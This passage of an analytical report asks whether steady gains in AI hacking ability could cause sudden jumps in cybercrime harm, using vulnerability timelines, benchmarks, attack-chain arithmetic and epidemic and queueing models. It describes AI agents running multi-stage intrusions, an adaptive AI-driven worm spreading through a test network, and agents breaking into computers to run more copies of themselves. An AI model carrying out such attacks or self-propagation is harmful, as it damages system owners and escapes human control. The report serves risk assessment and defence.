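# Can steady gains in AI capability hide sudden crossings of dangerous misuse thresholds? The evidence from cybersecurity

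## What is being measured, and what would count as a sudden crossing

Computer security means keeping people out of systems and data they have no right to use. Breaking in used to take a skilled person or a tool written by one. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good part of the work of breaking in. They read code, find mistakes in it and write software that exploits them. As "agents", which act on a computer unattended, they can also carry an attack from one step to the next. Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws.

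Companies and governments test models' hacking abilities, and the scores have mostly risen fairly steadily. People who plan for misuse care more about the damage hackers do, which may not track the scores. Models that improve a little every few months could leave cybercrime unchanged for years and then change it a great deal in a few weeks. They could also increase the damage gradually, or reduce it. Telling these cases apart requires clear terms, including a definition of "sudden" precise enough for evidence to show that a change wasn't sudden.

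### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. One from late 2025, nicknamed React2Shell, went through all the usual stages in about a week. React is a free software library for building websites, and one part of it, React Server Components, runs on the website's own server. According to Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution*, the flaw was in how this part handled data from a visitor's browser. A stranger could run commands on the server without a password by sending it specially prepared data. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's severity scale.

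Lachlan Davidson, an independent researcher, found the flaw and reported it on 29 November 2025 to Meta, the company that created React. He followed a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public is told only after the maker has had time to write a fix, or patch. CyberInsider dates the patches to 1 December. The public announcement followed on 3 December, and within hours several groups that Amazon's security staff link to the Chinese state were attacking servers that still ran the old version.

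Attackers needed an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Once somebody publishes an exploit, people who could never have written it can copy it, so Sophos expected more opportunistic attacks. By 6 December the security company Palo Alto Networks had counted more than 30 compromised organisations, according to Particle News' *React2Shell exploited in the wild*, while a scan of the internet found over 77,000 addresses still vulnerable. Each vulnerable system stays that way until someone installs the patch. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency team JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers used the flaw within a short period and caused several incidents at once, including the defacement of a website.

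At the time of these attacks, React2Shell was an n-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed or fixed but is still present on systems nobody has updated. It would have been a zero-day if the attackers had used it before a fix existed. Time-to-exploit is the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure or patching and its first known use in an attack. For React2Shell it was a matter of hours, and it is negative when the attack comes first. AI agents have already found zero-days for criminals. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports one in MONAI Label, a program for annotating medical images.

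AI also makes it harder to protect users in the period before a flaw is made public, when only the person who found it and the software's maker are supposed to know about it. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch came out, although he knew only roughly what the problem was. If attackers can do this routinely, a rumour about a flaw gives them much of the help that a full disclosure used to give.

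The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is one of two public catalogues that track vulnerabilities. It holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. React2Shell, for example, is CVE-2025-55182. Software makers, research groups and other authorised bodies assign the numbers. A published record needs little more than a number, a description and a public reference, so it shows that somebody reported a flaw but not that anybody exploited it.

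The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, or KEV, is far shorter. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains it. Under CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy. Failed attacks count as use, even against a honeypot (a decoy machine that defenders set up to observe intruders), but scanning for the flaw and researchers' demonstration code do not. In early December 2026 the catalogue held 1,814 entries with a due date, by the unofficial count in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order that accompanied the catalogue's launch, put the share of known vulnerabilities that attackers had ever used below 4%. A KEV entry shows that attackers tried to use a flaw, but not how many victims they reached or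 what those victims lost, which limits every argument that uses the catalogue to gauge harm.

The due dates bind US federal civilian agencies, and they put numbers on the patching cycle, the time that a well-run organisation has to install a fix. CISA tightened them in June 2026, and in its notice CISA (2026) warned that AI may narrow the time between a patch and its exploitation. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* gives the new limits as three days for the most dangerous flaws and 14 or 60 days for less dangerous ones. What decides the limit is

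- whether outsiders can reach the system,
- whether the flaw is in KEV,
- whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and
- whether success brings partial or total control.

According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, agencies may leave some low-risk flaws until the next major upgrade. For the worst flaws, they must also look for intruders, because a patch rarely removes someone who is already inside, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. CISA regularly uses the three-day limit. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, lists four flaws that CISA added on 20 November with a deadline of 23 November. Private companies are allowed to take longer.

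### How testers measure hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI says it began by asking chatbots questions, then moved to puzzles and later to simulated attacks, because the tests kept becoming too easy for the models. Three kinds of test are now common.

Capture-the-flag puzzles are the simplest tests. The tester hides a secret string, the flag, in a small program or server, and the model must find the weakness that exposes it. Scoring is automatic, and testers can run many puzzles with little effort. But somebody has usually planted the weakness, in far less code than a real product contains.

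Exploit-writing benchmarks start from real flaws. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on vulnerabilities in everyday programs, in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and in Linux, the operating system of most servers. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program. To succeed, the model must use the flaw to run its own commands with privileges it should not have, and prove it by fetching a flag from a protected place. A second AI system reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one. Testers can switch standard defences on and off to see how much each one hinders the model. The benchmark covers only the middle of an attack, because the model is given the flaw and the task ends at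 the break-in.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can complete a whole attack chain, the sequence of steps from first access to the attacker's goal. Every step must succeed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a range named The Last Ones, in which the model must steal data from a protected database inside a company. The attack takes 32 steps, which the designers group into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from one machine to another and take unfamiliar software apart to see how it works. Performance on separate tasks is a poor guide to performance on the whole chain. The security firm Irregular built its own scenario test because, according to its *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own errors.

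Ranges are limited too, because nobody fights back. RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now probably need live defenders who can detect and counter the attack. They concede that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

To compare models over several years, testers often convert scores into a cyber time horizon, which is the length of the hacking tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how AISI calculates this from a set of short, self-contained exercises. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. From a model's successes and failures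 across the whole set, it then calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes, so the model should solve about four in five tasks of this kind that take an expert 16 minutes.

The horizon also depends on the testers' choices. Requiring a 50% success rate instead of 80% would make it longer. A larger token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write during one attempt, would usually do the same. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens here and up to 100 million on its ranges. The measure also has a ceiling, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. Once a model solves nearly every task, the set can no longer show how far its ability extends.

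### Three curves that are easy to confuse

All these tests track what the best model can do. Wang and colleagues, for instance, ran their main experiments with the models' safeguards switched off, through the developers' special access programmes. That is the right way to find the limit of a model's ability, but an ordinary customer would not get the same help.

The capability available to attackers follows a separate curve, which is normally lower. Developers withhold some of their strongest models or give them only to selected organisations, and they train the public ones to refuse harmful requests. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are not bound by these controls, but they arrive later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, citing outside data, put the lag at four to eight months in late 2025. If the lag were constant, this curve would repeat the first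 one some months later. But access can also change overnight, when a company opens a restricted model to everyone or a strong open-weight model is released. The capability available to attackers then jumps, even though the best existing models have not improved that day.

How much a model matters also depends on who the attacker is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's money, expertise, tools and access to the rungs of a ladder. AI supplies some of the missing rungs. An intelligence service may already have them, and a novice may still lack several others, so the same model can matter little to both and a great deal to a competent gang in between.

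The third curve is the damage done, which is what matters in the end, and it can diverge from the other two. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports research by the security company VulnCheck. A VulnCheck researcher said that AI was, for now, helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them. The 1% figure shows that finding flaws is different from attacking through them, but it is weaker evidence that AI does little harm, because attackers use only a small share of all known flaws anyway, can use AI to exploit flaws that people discovered, and have no reason to report what their own agents find.

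### What counts as sudden

The word "threshold" has two meanings in this debate. A capability threshold is a level of ability, chosen in advance and open to revision, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A harm threshold is a point at which a small further gain in ability or access causes a large rise in damage. Nobody chooses where it lies, and it may be well above or below the capability threshold, or not exist at all. CSIS uses the term "gate" for the point where a given outcome becomes feasible for a given attacker. This is close to a harm threshold, but one more attacker gaining an ability doesn't necessarily cause a large rise in damage. A gate is also a harm threshold when many attackers are just short of the ability it requires, or when a single success does enormous damage.

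Here, a rise in harm is sudden if it is faster than the people responding to it can adapt, for example if it happens within one patching cycle or between two rounds of model testing. Let H(t) be the damage per month at time t, τ the time a response takes, and c the factor by which responders can raise their capacity in that time. The rise is sudden if H(t + τ) / H(t) is greater than c.

Suddenness in this sense depends on how fast damage rises, so even a smooth rise can be sudden. Suppose damage doubled smoothly every eight months. It would grow by about 4% in a 14-day patching window and 19% in a 60-day one. It would grow by about 30% between two rounds of testing three months apart (AISI made one estimate of the trend in November 2025 and the next in February 2026). Security teams could probably keep up with that, but a legislature that needs two years to pass a law would face eight times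 the damage. If damage instead doubled every two weeks, just as smoothly, it would grow almost twentyfold within 60 days, and hardly anyone could keep up.

The definition applies to total damage, not to single flaws. The React2Shell flaw went from no victims to dozens in three days, and attacks on other flaws had followed a similar pattern long before AI could help. A sudden crossing would mean that such bursts became so much more frequent or destructive that their total damage outpaced the response.

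### Where the three views part

Some people expect harm to stay low as long as models fail at some step that attacks depend on, then rise sharply once models master it. Others expect harm to rise steadily with capability, because attackers differ so much in skill and face so many other obstacles that each gain adds only a little. A third view is that defenders will benefit first, because software makers can use the strongest models on their own code before attackers have anything as good.

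*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and each camp can fit that finding into its account. The camps disagree about narrower questions of fact, including whether attacks now fail mostly at technical steps that models are about to master or because attackers lack things that no model supplies, and whether owners install patches faster than attackers produce exploits. Much also depends on how long defenders have the best models to themselves, and whether they fix what they find in that time.

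## Why steady gains could cause a sudden rise in harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from a type of attack with a simple formula:

H = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage one success causes. None of the three has to rise in step with the models' test scores. If one of them stays almost flat through several generations of models and then climbs within weeks, steady gains in ability will have caused a sudden rise in harm.

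Five mechanisms could turn steady gains in capability into a sudden rise in harm. Some make harm rise quickly but continuously, passing through every level in between. Others produce a discontinuity, a jump that doesn't shrink however small the change that triggers it. A continuous rise still counts as sudden, as defined above, if it ends before anyone can respond.

### Ladders and gates

Carter Musheno's CSIS analogy describes an attacker whose ladder gains rungs until it reaches a gate. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. In Musheno's terms, a model's skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens something that was holding a real attacker back.

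Progress toward an attack can go unnoticed. Suppose a gang lacks three of the skills it needs for an attack. One model supplies the first skill and a later model supplies the second. Test scores rise each time, but the gang still can't carry out the attack until a model supplies the third. If a thousand gangs lack only that same third skill, they all become able to attack at the same time.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a similar argument about money, which it calls "cost collapse". Some stages of an attack, such as finding a zero-day, have taken experts months, and this expense has kept most criminals out. If AI can do this work cheaply, that barrier disappears. The team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, picked seven typical attack chains and looked for the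 stages in each where attackers struggle most. The model it tested in early 2025 removed none of these bottlenecks. At that time, AI gave attackers more speed and scale, but no disruptive new ability.

Others think the change has already begun. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a "critical turning point" in which attackers moved, within a year, from using AI as an assistant to letting agents run multi-stage attacks, and AI can now supply expertise instantly. This is a claim about what attackers can do, and concluding that total damage will jump also requires explaining how those abilities would cause it.

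### Chains in which every step must succeed

The probability that an attack of n steps succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every step is equally reliable, this becomes P = pⁿ. The table uses n = 32, the number of steps in the simulated company attack in the cyber range The Last Ones.

| Reliability of each step | Whole chain, one try per step | Whole chain, one retry per step |
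|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99% |

As the reliability of each step rises from 90% to 98%, the attack's chance of success rises from low to about even. In a test of single steps, the same progress would look like a slight improvement in an already good model. The effect grows with the number of steps. In a 32-step attack, a 1% relative increase in each step's reliability multiplies the attack's chance of success by about 1.37.

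If a model can retry failed steps, the steep rise in its overall success comes at a lower per-step reliability. With one retry, a step fails only if both tries fail, so its reliability rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)². A model at 90% per step then does as well as a model at 99% without retries. But this assumes the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that lacks the skill for a step will probably fail at it again, and each failure may alert the defenders.

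Steps in a real attack also differ in difficulty, and one unreliable step can hold back the whole attack. If 31 steps are each 99% reliable and the last succeeds 1% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 0.7% of the time, and improving the first 31 steps hardly helps. Raising the last step's success rate to 50% raises the whole attack's to about 37%.

The table treats the steps as independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Anterola and colleagues avoid this assumption by defining each probability as the chance of completing a step given that all earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance of completing every step, but testing each step separately can't provide them.

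Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* how far a model can depart from the simple formula. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one after another and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first step right nearly every time. In the first experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning first, and even the best model's accuracy fell below half within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reason before answering didn't have this weakness.

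Under the simple formula, a model can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For a 50% chance of success, that is 34 steps if the model is 98% reliable on each step and 69 if it is 99% reliable. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the general point that the length of task a model can handle grows roughly as the inverse of its error rate. The same progress can therefore appear as a score slowly approaching 100% or as a time horizon that keeps doubling.

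The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that the task would take a person. Doubling the length of the task then squares the success rate, while doubling the model's horizon changes the success rate on a given task to its square root. A model with a two-hour horizon, meaning that it completes two-hour tasks half the time, would succeed 0.1% of the time at an attack that would take an expert 20 hours. If its horizon then doubled four times at regular intervals, its success rate would rise to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%.

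Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. With the rate of decline that Ord quotes for most models, the success rate in the example rises gradually over the four doublings, from 6% to 16%, 30%, 45% and 59%.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that the success curves behind this conclusion can't support it, because they average over many tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same curve as a risk that falls within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help to tell the two apart. Zhao applied this method to two releases of data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. In the first, the runs of five leading models were evidence against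 a falling risk, though only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

METR's tasks are mostly software work, so they are only a rough guide to hacking, but the dispute matters for the threshold view. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, a single network could become vulnerable as abruptly as in Ord's first model. Total damage across many different networks would still follow the less steep averaged curve.

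Results on The Last Ones fit a steep slope. In figures collected by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026. Neither ever finished. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22. GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview finished six of ten in a later round. Anterola and colleagues call the first completions a "capability-regime transition". A simpler explanation, consistent with the chain formula, is that reliability on each step rose smoothly until the chance of completing all 32 was large enough to observe. Ten attempts are also very few. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten in about one test out of nine.

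A chain of steps never creates a discontinuity by itself. The probability of completing the chain is the product of the step probabilities, so it varies smoothly with them and jumps only if one of them jumps.

### Attacks that start to pay

Criminals who want money have a reason to attack when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

P × G > C

G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of an attempt. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) compare gain and cost in a similar way for attacks on many victims at once. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals have therefore mostly left programs with few users alone. Honest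 researchers have too, because working on them brings little money or recognition.

As a result, small programs have probably accumulated flaws that nobody has looked for. Once the cost of looking falls below the gain, attackers find many years' worth of flaws, and there may be nobody to fix them. Carlini's team used a model to search 200 little-used browser extensions, confirmed 19 flaws and wrote to the developers, only one of whom replied.

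Suppose an attack on any firm in a large class of small firms costs $2,000 today and has a 10% chance of extorting between $4,000 and $6,000. Its expected return is then $400 to $600, depending on the firm. Suppose also that the cost falls by 22% every two months, the rate at which Xiao, Killian and colleagues found token costs falling for AI agents that attack programs on blockchains. No firm in the class would be worth attacking for almost ten months, and then all of them would become worth attacking over the next three months or so. The cost would fall at the same rate throughout, but anyone who watched only the number of attacks would have no warning.

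For a single target, attacks begin abruptly at break-even, because a rational criminal attacks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Attacks on a class of identical targets would all begin at the same point. If the targets were merely similar, attacks would still rise steeply, but the rise would be more gradual the more the targets differed. If the firms' values were spread evenly by order of magnitude between $10 and $100,000, costs falling at the same rate would take more than six years to make every firm worth attacking. The possibility of such a gradual rise is the main objection to the threshold view.

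Other changes can speed up the crossing. Making each step more reliable lowers the cost of each success, C/P. At $100 per attempt, a successful 32-step attack costs about $2,900 when each step is 90% reliable, $520 at 95% and $190 at 98%. Attackers' gains from each success can also rise. Attackers who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, now make much the same threat to everyone. Carlini and colleagues expect models to read what is on each machine and choose the threat that its owner would pay most to avoid.

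Criminals also don't have to wait until models are reliable. If a model makes too many errors for a hospital to use, an attacker using it loses only a proportional share of the takings, because a failed attempt on one victim doesn't spoil the others.

### Attacks that spread by themselves

A computer worm is a program that breaks into a machine, copies itself there, and then attacks other machines from it. In 2017 a worm called WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

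Whether an outbreak grows depends on R, the average number of further systems that each infected system infects. If R is below one, each generation is smaller than the last. An outbreak that begins on one machine then reaches 1/(1 − R) machines on average, which is ten when R is 0.9. If R is above one, the outbreak can grow until it runs short of uninfected machines. In a large network where every machine is equally exposed to every other, the share z that it finally reaches satisfies

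z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

At R = 0.9 the share is effectively zero. At 1.1 it is about 18%, and at 1.5 about 58%.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which studies AI agents that trade shares, defines R as the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of infection per contact. If agents become ten times more resistant to infection but have ten times as many contacts, R stays the same.

Suppose each infected machine tries to infect 20 others in a network of 100,000. At a success rate of 4.5% per try, an outbreak reaches about ten machines. At 5.5%, many outbreaks die out early by chance, but the others reach about 18,000 machines. A gain of one percentage point could easily be too small to distinguish from noise in a benchmark.

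Even so, the share of machines infected doesn't jump at the threshold. The curve bends sharply at R = 1 and climbs steeply from there, but at R = 1.01 the share is still only about 2%. Outbreaks near the threshold are also slow. At R = 1.1, it takes about 97 generations before a single generation includes 10,000 newly infected machines. That is about four days if each generation lasts an hour, but more than three months if each lasts a day, which would give defenders time to act.

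Real networks depart from the equation in other ways. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R among AI agents that infect one another through shared material. A few agents did most of the spreading, and R fell below one as uninfected agents ran out, so total infections grew roughly linearly. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), repeated contacts, limited capacity and shared causes of failure can move the threshold, so people have to estimate R separately for each deployment.

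Older worms carried a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws they targeted stopped them. An AI-driven worm can choose a new method for each machine, so a single patch lowers its R much less. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one on an open-weight model and released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines. In a week it spread to 61.8% of them on average. The worm runs on the computers it has captured, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing and any gain meets the break-even condition. But the researchers had given every machine common vulnerabilities, so the experiment shows that such a worm can sustain itself but doesn't measure its R on the internet.

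A true discontinuity can appear when attackers become more capable as their numbers grow. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) considers AI agents that break into computers to run more agents there. In each period, a population of N agents gains κpN members and loses μN, where p is the chance that a break-in succeeds, κ is the number of new agents each successful break-in adds, and μ is the fraction of agents that defenders shut down or that run out of resources. The population grows if p > μ/κ. For agents that work alone, p depends only on each agent's capability.

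If the agents collaborate, p rises with N, so whether a population grows can depend on its size. Suppose that κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, so that growth requires a success rate above 20%. Suppose also that 100 agents working together succeed 15% of the time and 1,000 agents succeed 25% of the time, and that the rate rises steadily with the logarithm of N in between. The critical size, at which the success rate reaches 20%, is then about 316 agents. A population of 300 dies out and one of 330 keeps growing, even though every agent is equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

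Better models would probably lower the critical size. A small improvement could then put a population above the threshold, and the outcome would change directly from extinction to growth. A test on a few agents would not detect this. Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a toy. It leaves out shortages of computers to capture and assumes that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones. If defenders notice large populations sooner, the losses μ also rise with N and may cancel the advantage of size.

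### Defenders who fall behind

How much damage an attack does depends partly on how soon somebody deals with it. In the simplest textbook queue, cases arrive at random and one team handles them in turn. The average number of open cases is

L = u / (1 − u)

where u is the load, meaning the rate at which cases arrive divided by the rate at which the team can close them. At 80% load there are four open cases on average, and at 95% there are 19. At 100% the average has no limit.

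Suppose a team can close ten cases a day. With eight new cases a day, it closes each one about half a day after it arrives. With 9.5 a day, it needs two days. If new cases grow by 3% a month, they rise from eight to 9.5 a day in just under six months and reach the team's limit of ten less than two months later. Shortly before that limit, at about 97% of capacity, the average delay passes three days, the time US agencies have to patch the most dangerous flaws. Growth stays at 3% a month throughout, and for most of the period the team seems to be coping.

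A team's backlog eventually levels off if the team is below full load, but above full load it keeps growing. The growth is gradual at first, though, so the backlog doesn't jump. A team that receives 10.3 cases a day and closes ten falls behind by about two a week, which leaves time to hire people or automate some of the work. Teams also take urgent cases first, so most of the delay falls on the less urgent ones. The danger is greater when delay creates new cases, as it can when an intruder whom nobody has removed breaks into other systems.

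### Abilities that change hands overnight

The mechanisms so far all start from a gradual change in ability, cost or workload, but a public release can suddenly give everybody an ability that had grown slowly inside a few companies.

Anterola and colleagues represent access with a multiplier, which is one for a model that the public can use through its developer's service. The multiplier is lower for a model with restricted access and can be higher than one for open weights, which users can build into their own tools. By their central estimates, the extra harm from a model that can finish The Last Ones stays below $1 billion a year only if restrictions cut attackers' effective use to about 1.5% of the public level. If a developer managed that and then opened the model to everyone, expected harm would rise about 67-fold without any gain in ability. Anterola and colleagues chose these inputs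 as illustrations, so the 67-fold figure is an example of how large such a rise could be, not a forecast.

A ready-made attack framework, software that guides a model through an attack, can have the same effect without any new model. Earlier evaluators had dismissed models small enough to run on a single graphics processor as too weak for serious attacks. Guan and colleagues found that supporting software made up for much of the knowledge such a model lacks. They have kept their code private and plan to share it only with vetted researchers. If they had published it, people who already had the model would have gained the ability at once, much like when somebody publishes an exploit.

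A release suddenly increases the ability available to attackers. The damage may follow more slowly, since criminals need time to learn a new tool and arrange how they will collect the money. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Releases can also trigger the other mechanisms. A security team working at 90% of capacity can take on about 11% more cases. If a release increases cases by 15% within a week, the backlog starts to grow without limit.

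## Why harm could rise as steadily as capability

People who expect harm to rise gradually can accept that one attacker, facing one network, may go from near-certain failure to likely success in a few months. They doubt that thousands of attackers would make that jump at the same time, because attackers and victims differ a great deal and much of a criminal's work isn't hacking. An earlier dispute about language models is also relevant, because abilities that seemed to appear suddenly turned out, at least in part, to have grown steadily.

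### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion.

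Experts could also misread a flat performance curve. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with much the same design and far more training.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced the jumps. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, it gets all L digits right with probability roughly pᴸ, the same formula as for an attack chain. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 50% to 90% raises the share of perfect answers from 3% to 59%. The average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 0.5, in proportion to the error rate.

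They tested this on GPT-3's attempts at two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only perfect answers counted, the skill seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many symbols needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance. Those models had seemed completely unable to do the arithmetic because the shorter test had too few questions to detect their rare successes.

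They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from which Wei and colleagues had taken many examples. Signs of emergence appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods, and two all-or-nothing methods accounted for over 92% of the cases that people had labelled emergent. One of these gives credit only if the model rates the correct choice as the most likely. When the researchers replaced it with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. They also made image models appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a strict enough score.

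This is less reassuring about misuse than about arithmetic, because a real attack is itself all-or-nothing. A thief who completes 31 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones doesn't get the database. Scoring the attempt differently would show that the thief's tools are improving, but successful thefts would still follow the steep curve.

An attack that only partly succeeds can still be worth something, though. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a criminal economy in which some groups specialise in breaking into systems and others in later stages of the crime. A gang that can get into a network but no further may therefore still be able to sell that access. Where criminals can trade separate steps like this, better models increase harm before the models can complete a whole attack.

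### Forecasting the jump

If a graded measure rises smoothly, testers might use it to forecast when the all-or-nothing score will rise sharply. Later research has had mixed success in making such forecasts.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On their main example benchmark, this probability was strongly correlated with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the wrong answers on offer, the share of strongly correlated questions fell to 40%, because the result then depended on how much probability the model gave to each wrong answer, which fluctuates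 as models grow. The Brier score didn't restore the correlation, even though it had removed LaMDA's jumps. Progress can therefore look smooth on average and still be hard to predict for a particular task.

One method that has done better, proposed in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), is to repeat a task until the model has succeeded a set number of times, which makes very low success rates measurable. If the second success comes on the 2,000th attempt, the rate is roughly 0.1%. The method needs tasks that a model can't pass by guessing, such as finding a hidden flag. It would take a lot of compute on a cyber range, where 2,000 attempts at 100 million tokens each would use 200 billion tokens.

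Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure how well a model predicts each next piece of text in solutions written by experts, which avoids the need for repeated attempts. They use these measurements to forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in training compute, with about half the error of existing methods. Testers could in principle do the same with records of expert hackers at work.

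*PACE* (2026) argues for predicting agents' performance from cheaper tests of the same underlying skills, such as planning and writing code. Irregular's experience with sequences of tasks is a reason for caution about such predictions.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shift abruptly at the same point, and interprets this as a real reorganisation inside the models. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. The ability still increases gradually when averaged over many runs, and the main argument for a gradual rise in harm relies on the same kind of averaging.

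### Many thresholds instead of one

Total damage can rise steadily even if each gang becomes dangerous abruptly, when models reach the level it needs. If the needs of a thousand gangs are spread evenly over ten generations of models, each generation enables about a hundred more gangs, and total damage rises in step with capability. Damage would jump only if many gangs needed the same level of capability.

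An experiment by Carlini and colleagues shows that thresholds can differ even for a single tool. They used language models to search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords, card numbers and other secrets. This cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for conventional software, but a model found over 600 passwords and the software about 300. They calculated that, ignoring the work of weeding out false hits, the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than $0.40 or a credit card number more than $4.48. Thieves who deal in different kinds of data would therefore switch to the same tool at different times as its price fell.

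The argument can be made exact for targets of different value. Let v be what an attacker gains from a successful attack on a target, and suppose that the number of targets worth more than v follows a power law:

N(v) = K × v⁻ᵃ

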